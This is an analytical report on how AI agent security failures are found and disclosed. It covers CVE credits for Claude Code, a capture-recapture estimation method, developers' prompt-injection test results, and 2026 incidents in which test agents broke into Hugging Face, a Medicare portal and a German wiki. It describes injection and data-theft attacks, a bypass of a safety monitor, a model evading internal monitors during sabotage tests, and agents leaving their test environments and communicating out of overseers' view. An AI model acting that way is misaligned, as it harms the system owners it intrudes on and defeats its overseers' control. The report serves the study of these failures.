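| CVE-2025-66032 | Harmful commands passed as read-only | RyotaK (GMO Flatt Security) | GitHub Advisory Database |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Secret keys leaked before the trust prompt | None | Anthropic |
| CVE-2026-24052 | Lookalike web domains passed as trusted | 47sid-praetorian | OSV |
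| CVE-2026-24053 | File writes through Zsh shell syntax | alexbernier | GitLab Advisory Database |
| CVE-2026-24887 | Command ran without approval through find | alexbernier | OSV |
| CVE-2026-25723 | File writes through piped sed commands | nil221 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Project settings could skip the trust prompt | cantina_xyz | GitLab Advisory Database |
| CVE-2026-55607 | Sandbox escape through Git worktrees | metnew | Corgea |

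Sixteen of the 18 advisories (89%) credit outside finders, and two credit nobody. None credits hired testers, Anthropic's own staff (before or after launch), users, victims or attackers. The 16 credits go to 12 people or groups, four of which have two each.

The zeros are less certain than they look, because nine of the 16 credits consist only of a HackerOne username. Some usernames are easy to trace (wunderwuzzi23 is Rehberger), but we can't tell from a username whether someone was searching for flaws or hit one while working on something else. A few of the "outside finders" may be users.

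Outside researchers found one of the two failures without a credit, so a missing credit does not show that Anthropic's staff found the failure. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) say in *Caught in the Hook* that their team at the security company Check Point discovered CVE-2026-21852, which let a malicious project steal the user's secret key for Anthropic's services. Check Point also claims CVE-2025-59536, for which the advisory credits "avivdon", presumably Aviv Donenfeld. Counting CVE-2026-21852 as an outside find brings the total to 17 out of 18.

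That leaves CVE-2025-52882, which let a web page connect to Claude Code's editor extension and read the user's files. Its finder remains unknown. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) could be mistaken for the original report because it analyzes the flaw in detail and includes a video of the attack, but Datadog published it two months after Anthropic's advisory and didn't claim the discovery. Someone working only from the GitLab Advisory Database might miss the case, because its entry, *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), is now labeled a duplicate with no affected versions.

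The official CVE records have a "discovery" field that could have settled both cases, but its value is "UNKNOWN" in MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) and *CVE-2025-59536* (2025). The advisory for the second flaw credits an outsider, so "UNKNOWN" may be a default that nobody changed.

Two Copilot Chat cases suggest that a tally of Microsoft's acknowledgements would have gaps as well. *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* (Underhill, 2025) names Omer Mayraz as the finder of a critical flaw that GitHub fixed. Tenable found that a file's name could carry a prompt injection, but according to its *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor didn't consider this a security issue and won't release a fix. Outsiders found both problems, but a list of credits for repaired vulnerabilities would include only Mayraz.

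### Why almost every credit goes to an outsider

Failures that staff fix before launch seldom get an advisory, because no released version was affected. Developers can also fix a released product without publishing an advisory. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in other people's software, and notes there that some maintainers did this. When developers publish an advisory for a flaw their own staff found, they have little reason to credit themselves, so the failure would be among the advisories with no credit.

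The 89% therefore describes who gets public credit, and the list would look much the same however many failures a company's own staff found first. Anthropic's staff might have found 20 failures in Claude Code before its releases or 2,000, and the 16 credits in the sample would still all go to outsiders.

The sample shows that outsiders found at least 17 failures in released versions of Claude Code, so Anthropic's testing had either missed those failures or not stopped them from shipping. Judging whether 17 is a lot requires comparing it with Anthropic's own list of failures.

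### The overlap method

Comparing two lists of failures gives an estimate of how many exist in total, including those nobody has found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the whole population that they marked.

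All the numbers in this part are invented. Suppose a developer finds 40 failures in a product, outsiders find 30, and 12 are on both lists. Outsiders thus found 12 of the developer's 40, or 30%. If they are equally good at finding the failures the developer missed, their 30 failures should be about 30% of everything there is to find, which puts the total at 100. Written as a formula, with n1 and n2 for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number in common:

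total ≈ n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the two lists contain 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain undiscovered. The known ones divide as follows:

| Found by | Failures | Share of the 58 known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 28 | 48% |
| Both | 12 | 21% |
| Outsiders only | 18 | 31% |

Outsiders alone found 31% of the known failures, but a list made only from outside reports would put their share at 100%. Outsiders found between 31% and 52% of the failures first, depending on who was earlier on the 12 that both sides found. The coding of "already tracked" replies affects this estimate. If GitHub's reply to Rehberger was accurate, his finding belongs among the failures that both sides found, and the date on GitHub's ticket would show who was first.

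The estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold. A standard small-sample version of the formula gives 97 for these numbers, with a 95% range of about 65 to 129. Matching errors also affect the estimate, which rises from 100 to 120 if someone overlooks two of the 12 matches.

The main assumption is independence, meaning that a failure on the developer's list is as likely as any other to appear on the outsiders' list. There are good reasons to doubt this, some of which would make the estimate too high and others too low.

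Some failures are much easier to find than others. Sending data out by loading an image is a well-known technique that anyone can try on a new assistant, as Willison's list of products suggests. Suppose a product has 100 failures, 40 easy and 60 hard. The developer finds 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. Outsiders find 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 30. The lists are as long as before, but they now have about 18 failures in common because both sides mostly found the easy ones. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67, when the true total is 100. The estimate also falls when both sides use the same techniques, and it would fall if they searched with the same AI models.

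Repairs before launch push the estimate up. Suppose the product again has 100 failures and the developer finds 40, but fixes 20 of them before release. Outsiders then find 30% of the 80 that remain, which is 24, including 6 of the 20 that the developer knew about and hadn't fixed. The formula now gives 40 × 24 / 6, or 160. Applying it only to failures that were present at launch gives 20 × 24 / 6, or 80, and adding back the 20 early repairs brings the total to the correct 100. This correction is possible only if the developer says which failures it fixed before launch.

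Secrecy and specialisation can also reduce the overlap. Outsiders usually can't see an assistant's internal code, and staff may avoid areas that a bounty programme already covers. In real data, some of these effects would partly cancel out, and I doubt anyone could know the direction of the remaining error in advance.

Evidence from other software suggests that overlap between finders can be small. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the vendor) each year. At that rate, Tenable and Rehberger's near-collision over url_safe would be a surprising coincidence. It would be less surprising if failures in assistants are easier to rediscover, which seems plausible because many of them follow a known pattern. But a handful of collisions can't establish a rate, especially since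 collisions are memorable.

### What developers would have to publish

To work out the true share, outsiders would need the developer's list in a form they could match with their own. For each failure, including those repaired before launch, it would have to give:

- the product, the affected component and the failure class, in enough detail to recognise a match
- the date on which the developer first knew about it, and the category of the finder
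- whether any released version contained it, and when the repair took effect
- the date of every later report of the same failure, including those closed as duplicates.

Totals alone wouldn't be enough. If a developer announced that its staff had found 400 failures and outsiders 30, nobody could calculate how many failures both groups had found or check whether the two totals used the same unit.

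Developers can prove when they knew about a failure without publishing its details, which they reasonably object to doing before it is repaired. Anthropic already does this for the flaws it finds in other people's software. Its ledger lists a hash for each finding, which is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, and changing the text changes the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how readers can check a hash once Anthropic has disclosed the finding. If a developer published hashes for failures in its own assistants, anyone could verify after a repair whether the failure had been "already tracked internally".

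A developer could leave embarrassing failures out of this kind of ledger, or pad it with trivial ones to make its own testing look better. To detect this, an independent auditor would have to compare a sample of the developer's internal tickets with the published entries.

Without any new system, developers could fill in the discovery field in their CVE records and credit their own staff in advisories. A vendor that closes a report as already known could also tell the finder the date of the original ticket and whether it came from staff or another outsider.

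## What developers' own testing found before launch

Developers don't publish dated lists of the failures they found themselves, which the overlap method needs. The closest substitutes are the documents they release with a product, such as announcements and system cards. In many of these, developers warn about prompt injection, so they foresaw that class of failure. It is harder to find a route, meaning the particular page, message or series of steps that makes one product fail. A developer can correctly predict that web pages will hijack its agent without knowing which page will do it.

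### Warnings without numbers

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, it warned of prompt injection but gave no counts or details of what its red-teamers (people who deliberately attack a product to find its weaknesses) had found. It acknowledged that the limits on its own browsing plugin reduced some risks without eliminating them. It also cited its GPT-4 system card, but on a different risk, that people would rely too much on the model's answers.

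In April 2023, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert on the GPT-4 red team, asked in the Financial Times what would happen if a chatbot could post someone's private information online or access their bank account.

On 15 May, 53 days after the launch, *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* (Willison, 2023) linked to the first plugin attack Willison had seen in the wild. Someone had added instructions to the end of a video's transcript, which ChatGPT read through a plugin called VoxScript. The first working theft of private data he had seen, by Johann Rehberger, followed four days later. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes how the WebPilot plugin opened a page containing instructions, the Zapier plugin fetched the user's latest email, and WebPilot sent the email's contents out in a web address.

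OpenAI's testers had foreseen this class of failure, but they probably couldn't have tried either route, because neither VoxScript nor WebPilot was among the twelve plugins that other companies had built for the launch. OpenAI also limited plugins to people from a waitlist at first, so for some of those 53 days few outsiders had any plugins to attack.

Anthropic's computer use launched on 22 October 2024 with a similar warning. In *Developing a computer use model*, the company said that its safety teams had identified prompt injection as a concern and that users should take precautions. Willison (2024) quoted a more detailed passage from the model card. Anthropic had built internal sets of injection attacks and trained the model on adversarial conversations. It recommended running computer use in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), limiting its access to data and websites,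 and keeping a person involved. Neither the announcement nor that passage gives a success rate for the attacks.

Two days after the launch, Martin (2024), writing for the security company HiddenLayer, published an attack in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*. The next day, *ZombAIs* (Willison, 2024) linked to another attack, by Rehberger, who had made a web page that simply asked the computer to download a "support tool" and launch it. Claude downloaded the file, worked out that it had to make it executable, and ran it. The program then connected the machine to a server from which an attacker could control it.

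The attack was so simple that Anthropic's staff probably knew attacks like it would work and released the beta with advice on containing the damage. The coding scheme still credits the outsiders because they have the earliest dated record of a specific failure, although Anthropic may have known about the problem before they published.

Anthropic described one failure of its own in detail. While staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. This failure belongs in the category "developer before launch", which had no entries in the sample of Claude Code advisories.

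### Operator's 31 scenarios

OpenAI published counts from its testing of Operator, the browser agent it released on 23 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), staff from the safety, security and product teams first attacked a version with no safeguards. OpenAI then added safeguards and invited outside red-teamers in twenty countries to get around them. It advised the red-teamers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, so some created mock websites and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst cases.

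OpenAI collected 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had each fooled an older version of the model. With no mitigations, the attacks succeeded 62% of the time. Instructions in the prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model reduced it to 23%, or about seven of the 31. OpenAI reviewed the results by hand and judged that only one truly concerning example remained.

A separate monitor, which watches the screen and pauses Operator when it detects a possible injection, caught that example. The monitor missed one of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions and raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. When OpenAI later rebuilt Operator on its o3 model and repeated the 31-scenario test, the injections' success rate fell only from 23% to 20%.

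The 31 scenarios are rare evidence of what a developer found before launch, which is needed to calculate how much its findings overlap with outsiders' later reports. OpenAI and its testers had found at least 31 ways to mislead the model, although OpenAI noted that not all were real concerns. But it illustrated only one mitigated attack, an email asking Operator to complete a survey, so outsiders can't tell whether a later report matches one of the others.

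OpenAI also tested for mistakes that no attacker had caused. On 100 typical tasks, a version without safeguards made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe. For example, it emailed the wrong recipient and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Asking the user for confirmation reduced the risk by about 90%. Security researchers rarely write about errors like these, so developers' tests are probably the better source.

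Rehberger soon got past the monitor. In one demonstration, Operator visited a site where the user was logged in and leaked the user's private email address. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* that he had made the demonstrations to show that a motivated attacker could bypass the monitor, and that he had shared them with OpenAI about three weeks earlier. Willison (2025) linked to the write-up on 17 February, 25 days after the launch. If Rehberger published it around then, OpenAI had the report within roughly four days of the launch.

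Both results can be right, because the monitor caught nearly all of the attacks in OpenAI's collection and Rehberger wrote a new one. OpenAI had already seen how much the monitor's performance depended on which attacks it had collected. After one red-teaming session found new attacks, the company raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

### Testers with early access

For ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, OpenAI had several cybersecurity organisations look for injections while its own staff did the same. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) doesn't name them or describe their attacks, which OpenAI withheld to avoid helping future attackers. It gives four results for the model on its own, without the product's other defences:

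| Attack | Model resisted |
|---|---|
| Synthetic instructions on web pages, read as text | 99.5% |
| Instructions on web pages, from red-teaming, in the visual browser | 95% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 78% |
| Stealing data the agent first had to fetch | 67% |

The last kind of attack therefore succeeded a third of the time. The o3 version of Operator had scored slightly better on both theft tests, with 80% and 75%. OpenAI compensated in the product by switching off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, restricting the agent's network access from the command line and requiring users to watch it work on sensitive sites. It published no success rate for the complete product.

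VentureBeat reported 110 attack attempts before this launch. The people who made them had biosafety-related PhDs, so the attempts seem to have concerned biological misuse and shouldn't be counted as injection tests, whose total number is still missing.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, with help from ChatGPT agent itself, found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could let an attacker remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on sites where the user was logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities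 within one business day.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had even more privileged access. From May 2025, it could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and work without triggering account bans. It filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, but most probably fall outside this report's definition of a failure because the project concerned safeguards against biological misuse.

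The coding scheme counts companies commissioned by a developer on the developer's side. Government institutes are harder to classify because they work under voluntary agreements and have their own reasons for testing, but have access that ordinary researchers lack. It seems best to give them a separate category and calculate the outsiders' share twice, once with the institutes counted as outsiders and once with them counted on the developer's side.

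OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with both vulnerabilities in it, however CAISI is classified. A census should therefore record who found each failure and, separately, whether they found it before release.

### Claude in Chrome at 1.4% and 16.7%

Anthropic has tested its browser extension repeatedly since the pilot, so it is the best example of what a success rate means. *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, dated 25 August 2025, reports 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the mitigations reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in a mode where Claude asks for fewer approvals, so they were harsher than ordinary use.

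In one successful attack, an email claiming to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic found this attack itself, stopped it with new defences before the pilot, and described it publicly. It also said that other vulnerabilities remained. It limited the pilot to 1,000 users and blocked the extension from certain kinds of sites, including financial services.

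In November 2025 Anthropic reported results from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against its Opus 4.5 model, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. Anthropic warned that even a success rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk and that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

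In 2026 Anthropic tried stronger attacks sourced by professional red-teamers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of them succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, about twelve times the earlier rate of 1.4%. Without safeguards the rate was 17.6%, so the defences that had stopped most of the automated attacks did little against these. Anthropic had also changed how it graded the results and let the model think for longer, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, I think the 1.4% shows little more than resistance to attacks Anthropic already knew about.

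Newer models did far better on the same stronger test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.8% of cases without safeguards and in none with them. Attacks on Fable 5 with safeguards succeeded in 0.3% of cases. Anthropic has retired the original test because its newest models no longer failed it.

| Product and date | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions | 62% | 23%, without the monitor |
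| Claude in Chrome pilot, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards, retested in 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude in Chrome with Opus 5, 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | 3.8% | 0% |

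The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of attacks. The security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^n

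If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rate is close to this at ten attempts but much lower at 100, which suggests that almost every attack fails in some scenarios while attacks in others succeed quickly. An average rate doesn't show this difference, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for the weak scenarios.

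Injection success rates also varied with the kind of task. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful injections against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader Gray Swan test.

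Some developers publish much less. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI reported them for one, and Google reported none for Gemini. A developer that publishes poor results may therefore look worse than one that publishes nothing.

### Automated attackers

OpenAI's testing of ChatGPT Atlas, its AI browser, continued after launch. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the browser agent. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from what succeeds:

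1. The attacking model writes an injection, such as an email with instructions in it.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would react and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI uses successful attacks to train the browser agent and improve its other defences.

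OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning. In one example, it planted an email with instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation instead. OpenAI said the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. In December 2025, the company announced that it had released a security update to Atlas in response to a new class of these attacks.

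This is good evidence that developers find new attack routes after launch as well as before it. But OpenAI gave no date for the discovery, no count of the attacks and no success rate, so the Atlas case doesn't show how long the fix took. OpenAI also said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The same approach produced the figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from an automated attacker called GPT-Red, up from 96.23%. The lower figure matches the 3.77% failure rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so part of the gain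 may come from familiarity with that style of attack. Gray Swan ran a separate outside test.

OpenAI released Astra with other known weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures did not establish reliability across settings.

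### Who described the first failure

The launch documents show a more even result than the Claude Code advisories did. The table below is this report's own tally of six products. For each product, it names whoever found the earliest injection failure that has a specific public description. It counts days from launch to the earliest dated publication of an outside finding, so the figures are upper limits on how long outsiders took to find a failure.

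| Product | Launch | Credit | Days to outside publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | Outsider | 53 |
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | Outsider | 2 |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | OpenAI | 25 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | CAISI | 57 |
| Claude in Chrome | 25 August 2025 | Anthropic | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

Developers get credit for two products, outsiders for two, and a government institute for one, while credit for the remaining product is unknown. This count could easily change. OpenAI gets credit for Operator only because its system card included the survey email, and that example shows the final model handling the attack correctly, not an older version falling for it. Without that example, Rehberger would get the credit. Anthropic's credit for Claude in Chrome covers only injection. Manifold Security found a different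 class of flaw in the extension, forged clicks, which a test of how the model responds to hidden instructions would not have caught.

The number of days depends on outsiders' access to the product and attention to it, as well as on how well the developer tested it. Computer use was a public beta, and by late 2024 several researchers knew what to try on any new agent. For ChatGPT agent, the 57-day count ends when OpenAI published its account of CAISI's work, but CAISI did that work in July, the month of the launch.

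### Releases held back

Sometimes a developer's tests stop a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI had already paused a large training run that summer after introducing new safety and security requirements. It restarted the run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones.

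Developers get no credit for such decisions in a tally of failures. The counting rule proposed earlier includes only products that reached users, so it leaves out whatever OpenAI's testers found in GPT-6.1 Astra unless the company later releases the model. Dropping that condition would add many prototypes that nobody intended to release. It would be more useful to keep a separate list of announced or planned releases that developers delayed or cancelled because of their own tests, with the date of each decision and the failure that led to it.

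## Unauthorised agent actions in 2026 and who noticed them

Most of the failures described so far needed someone to trigger them. In 2026 developers also disclosed failures with no attacker, in which an agent working on a task or test that its own developer had set got into someone else's computer systems.

These cases don't start with a bug report, so the usual measure, the time from private report to fix, can't be applied. Two other intervals are more useful. Event-to-detection time runs from the agent's first unauthorised action until somebody notices it. Event-to-notification time runs from the same action until the developer tells the organisation whose system the agent entered.

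### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents through an internal test of hacking skills. According to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents first acted on 9 July and last acted on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. The worst of the intrusion happened between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face therefore took at most about four days to notice.

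Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an alert system that uses language models to separate real signals from noise, and says that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model the agent ran on or who operated it.

OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents were behind the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert flagged unusual activity. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

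OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face's disclosure had already been public for three days.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team observed agents reaching the internet without permission about six weeks before the intrusion. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident didn't know how the agents had been communicating with one another, although another team had seen some of this communication in May.

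OpenAI's staff were the first to see agents getting out of the test environment, and Hugging Face was the first to see the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone who recorded both as a single event could credit either company with finding it.

There is little independent evidence about OpenAI's side of the timeline. OpenAI commissioned two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July, which excludes the alert and the discovery on 20 July. An earlier article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), cites a Reuters report that employees began to see signs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which fits OpenAI's account.

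The agents also used four accounts on four other services. On 28 July OpenAI said it would continue notifying the owners of affected services directly, but didn't say when it had notified each of them.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took much longer to come out. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got past the restrictions on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and read files that weren't public. Services Australia, which runs the portal, didn't notice.

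The best record of what followed is a set of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
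| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Australia announces it |

OpenAI found the case while searching the records of billions of past agent runs, in a review it started after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company had received no alert about the case and might not have searched the records without the intrusion.

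The notification came 83 days after the event. Counting from 18 June, the date in some early coverage, to 10 September gives 84, but that mixes an American date with an Australian one. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed after that. Better monitoring could shorten the first period, and OpenAI could have ended the second at any time by sending an email.

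OpenAI said it had delayed because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company should have passed on partial information much sooner. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already said investigators would ask why the government's own systems missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

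OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The notification clock stops when the developer sends a notice, so it excludes such delays. The extra day and a half made little difference after 83 days, but a similar delay could matter if an agent were still inside a system.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's contact with three other government websites as entirely normal. But by the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

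### Outsiders and the German wiki

Outside researchers made one of the 2026 cases public. The Nightingale Collective and its collaborators found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed its role the next day.

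Fortune (2026) reported that the wiki's moderators had noticed the pages much earlier and began deleting them in June. The researchers also saw that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki. They concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. This is an inference, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

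OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode. In its defence, it said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. This defence has some merit. The Next Web points out that the European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and thousands of unwanted wiki posts don't clearly count as either. But OpenAI could have told the moderators who was filling their site even without a standard.

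### Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reports that Anthropic's evaluations went back to April and that the company had misconfigured them.

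Google confirmed a similar case in September, after a press report. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, which is doubtful because Anthropic's cases go back to April.

UK AISI observed 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own. This is the only one of these cases with a known total from which to calculate a rate. If no run contained more than one such action, they occurred in about 16% of runs. That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because evaluators choose difficult tasks and sometimes switch off safeguards.

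When an outside evaluator runs the test, it may be unclear who should tell the affected party. OpenAI has promised to review its approach to third-party testing and set clearer procedures for notifying people of incidents.

### Days to detection, notification and publication

We calculated the day counts below ourselves, starting from the first known unauthorised action in each case. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows the possible range.

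| Event | First to notice | Days to detection | Days to notifying the affected party | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, from 9 July | Hugging Face | Up to 4 | 11 or 12 | 7 |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI | Up to 54 | 83 | 97 |
| DseWiki, by June | Moderators, as far as is known | Unknown | Unknown | At least 66 |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 91 to 120 |
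| Meta's testing, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's test, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 93 to 152, to Google's confirmation |
| UK AISI's runs, date unknown | UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion when OpenAI contacted it, so the 11 or 12 days measure how long Hugging Face waited to learn whose agents were responsible. For Anthropic, the range applies only to the earliest case.

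Only two rows have figures for all three intervals, and OpenAI operated the agents in both. The seven-day publication time for Hugging Face is also due to the victim, as OpenAI did not make its own announcement until day 12.

### Remedies without a patch

Repair time can be measured for part of a case like this. Hugging Face closed the route that the agents had used, and OpenAI reported a flaw in a third-party tool to its maker, JFrog, which fixed it. Each repair could have its own report date and fix date, but neither stops an agent from looking for another way in.

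OpenAI's first repair shows that a fix date can be misleading. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, then blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server. It had finished by 8 July, which would usually be recorded as a three-day fix. But according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents regained internet access that same day, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began on 9 July.

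The later remedies were mostly containment. OpenAI deactivated the research model that had driven the intrusion and restricted access to it, delayed some training runs and put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline, and its minister asked for the data to move to a newer government site. The end date of a pause shows only when the developer felt ready to resume. Better monitoring is easier to assess because, if it works, the time from event to detection should be shorter in the next set of cases.

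### Proposed deadlines

In September, OpenAI set targets for publishing incidents. An Australian official's email, among the documents tabled in November, cites news reports that the company would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The email doesn't say when the count starts. If it starts only once OpenAI considers a case ready, the target wouldn't cover the wait Australia complained about.

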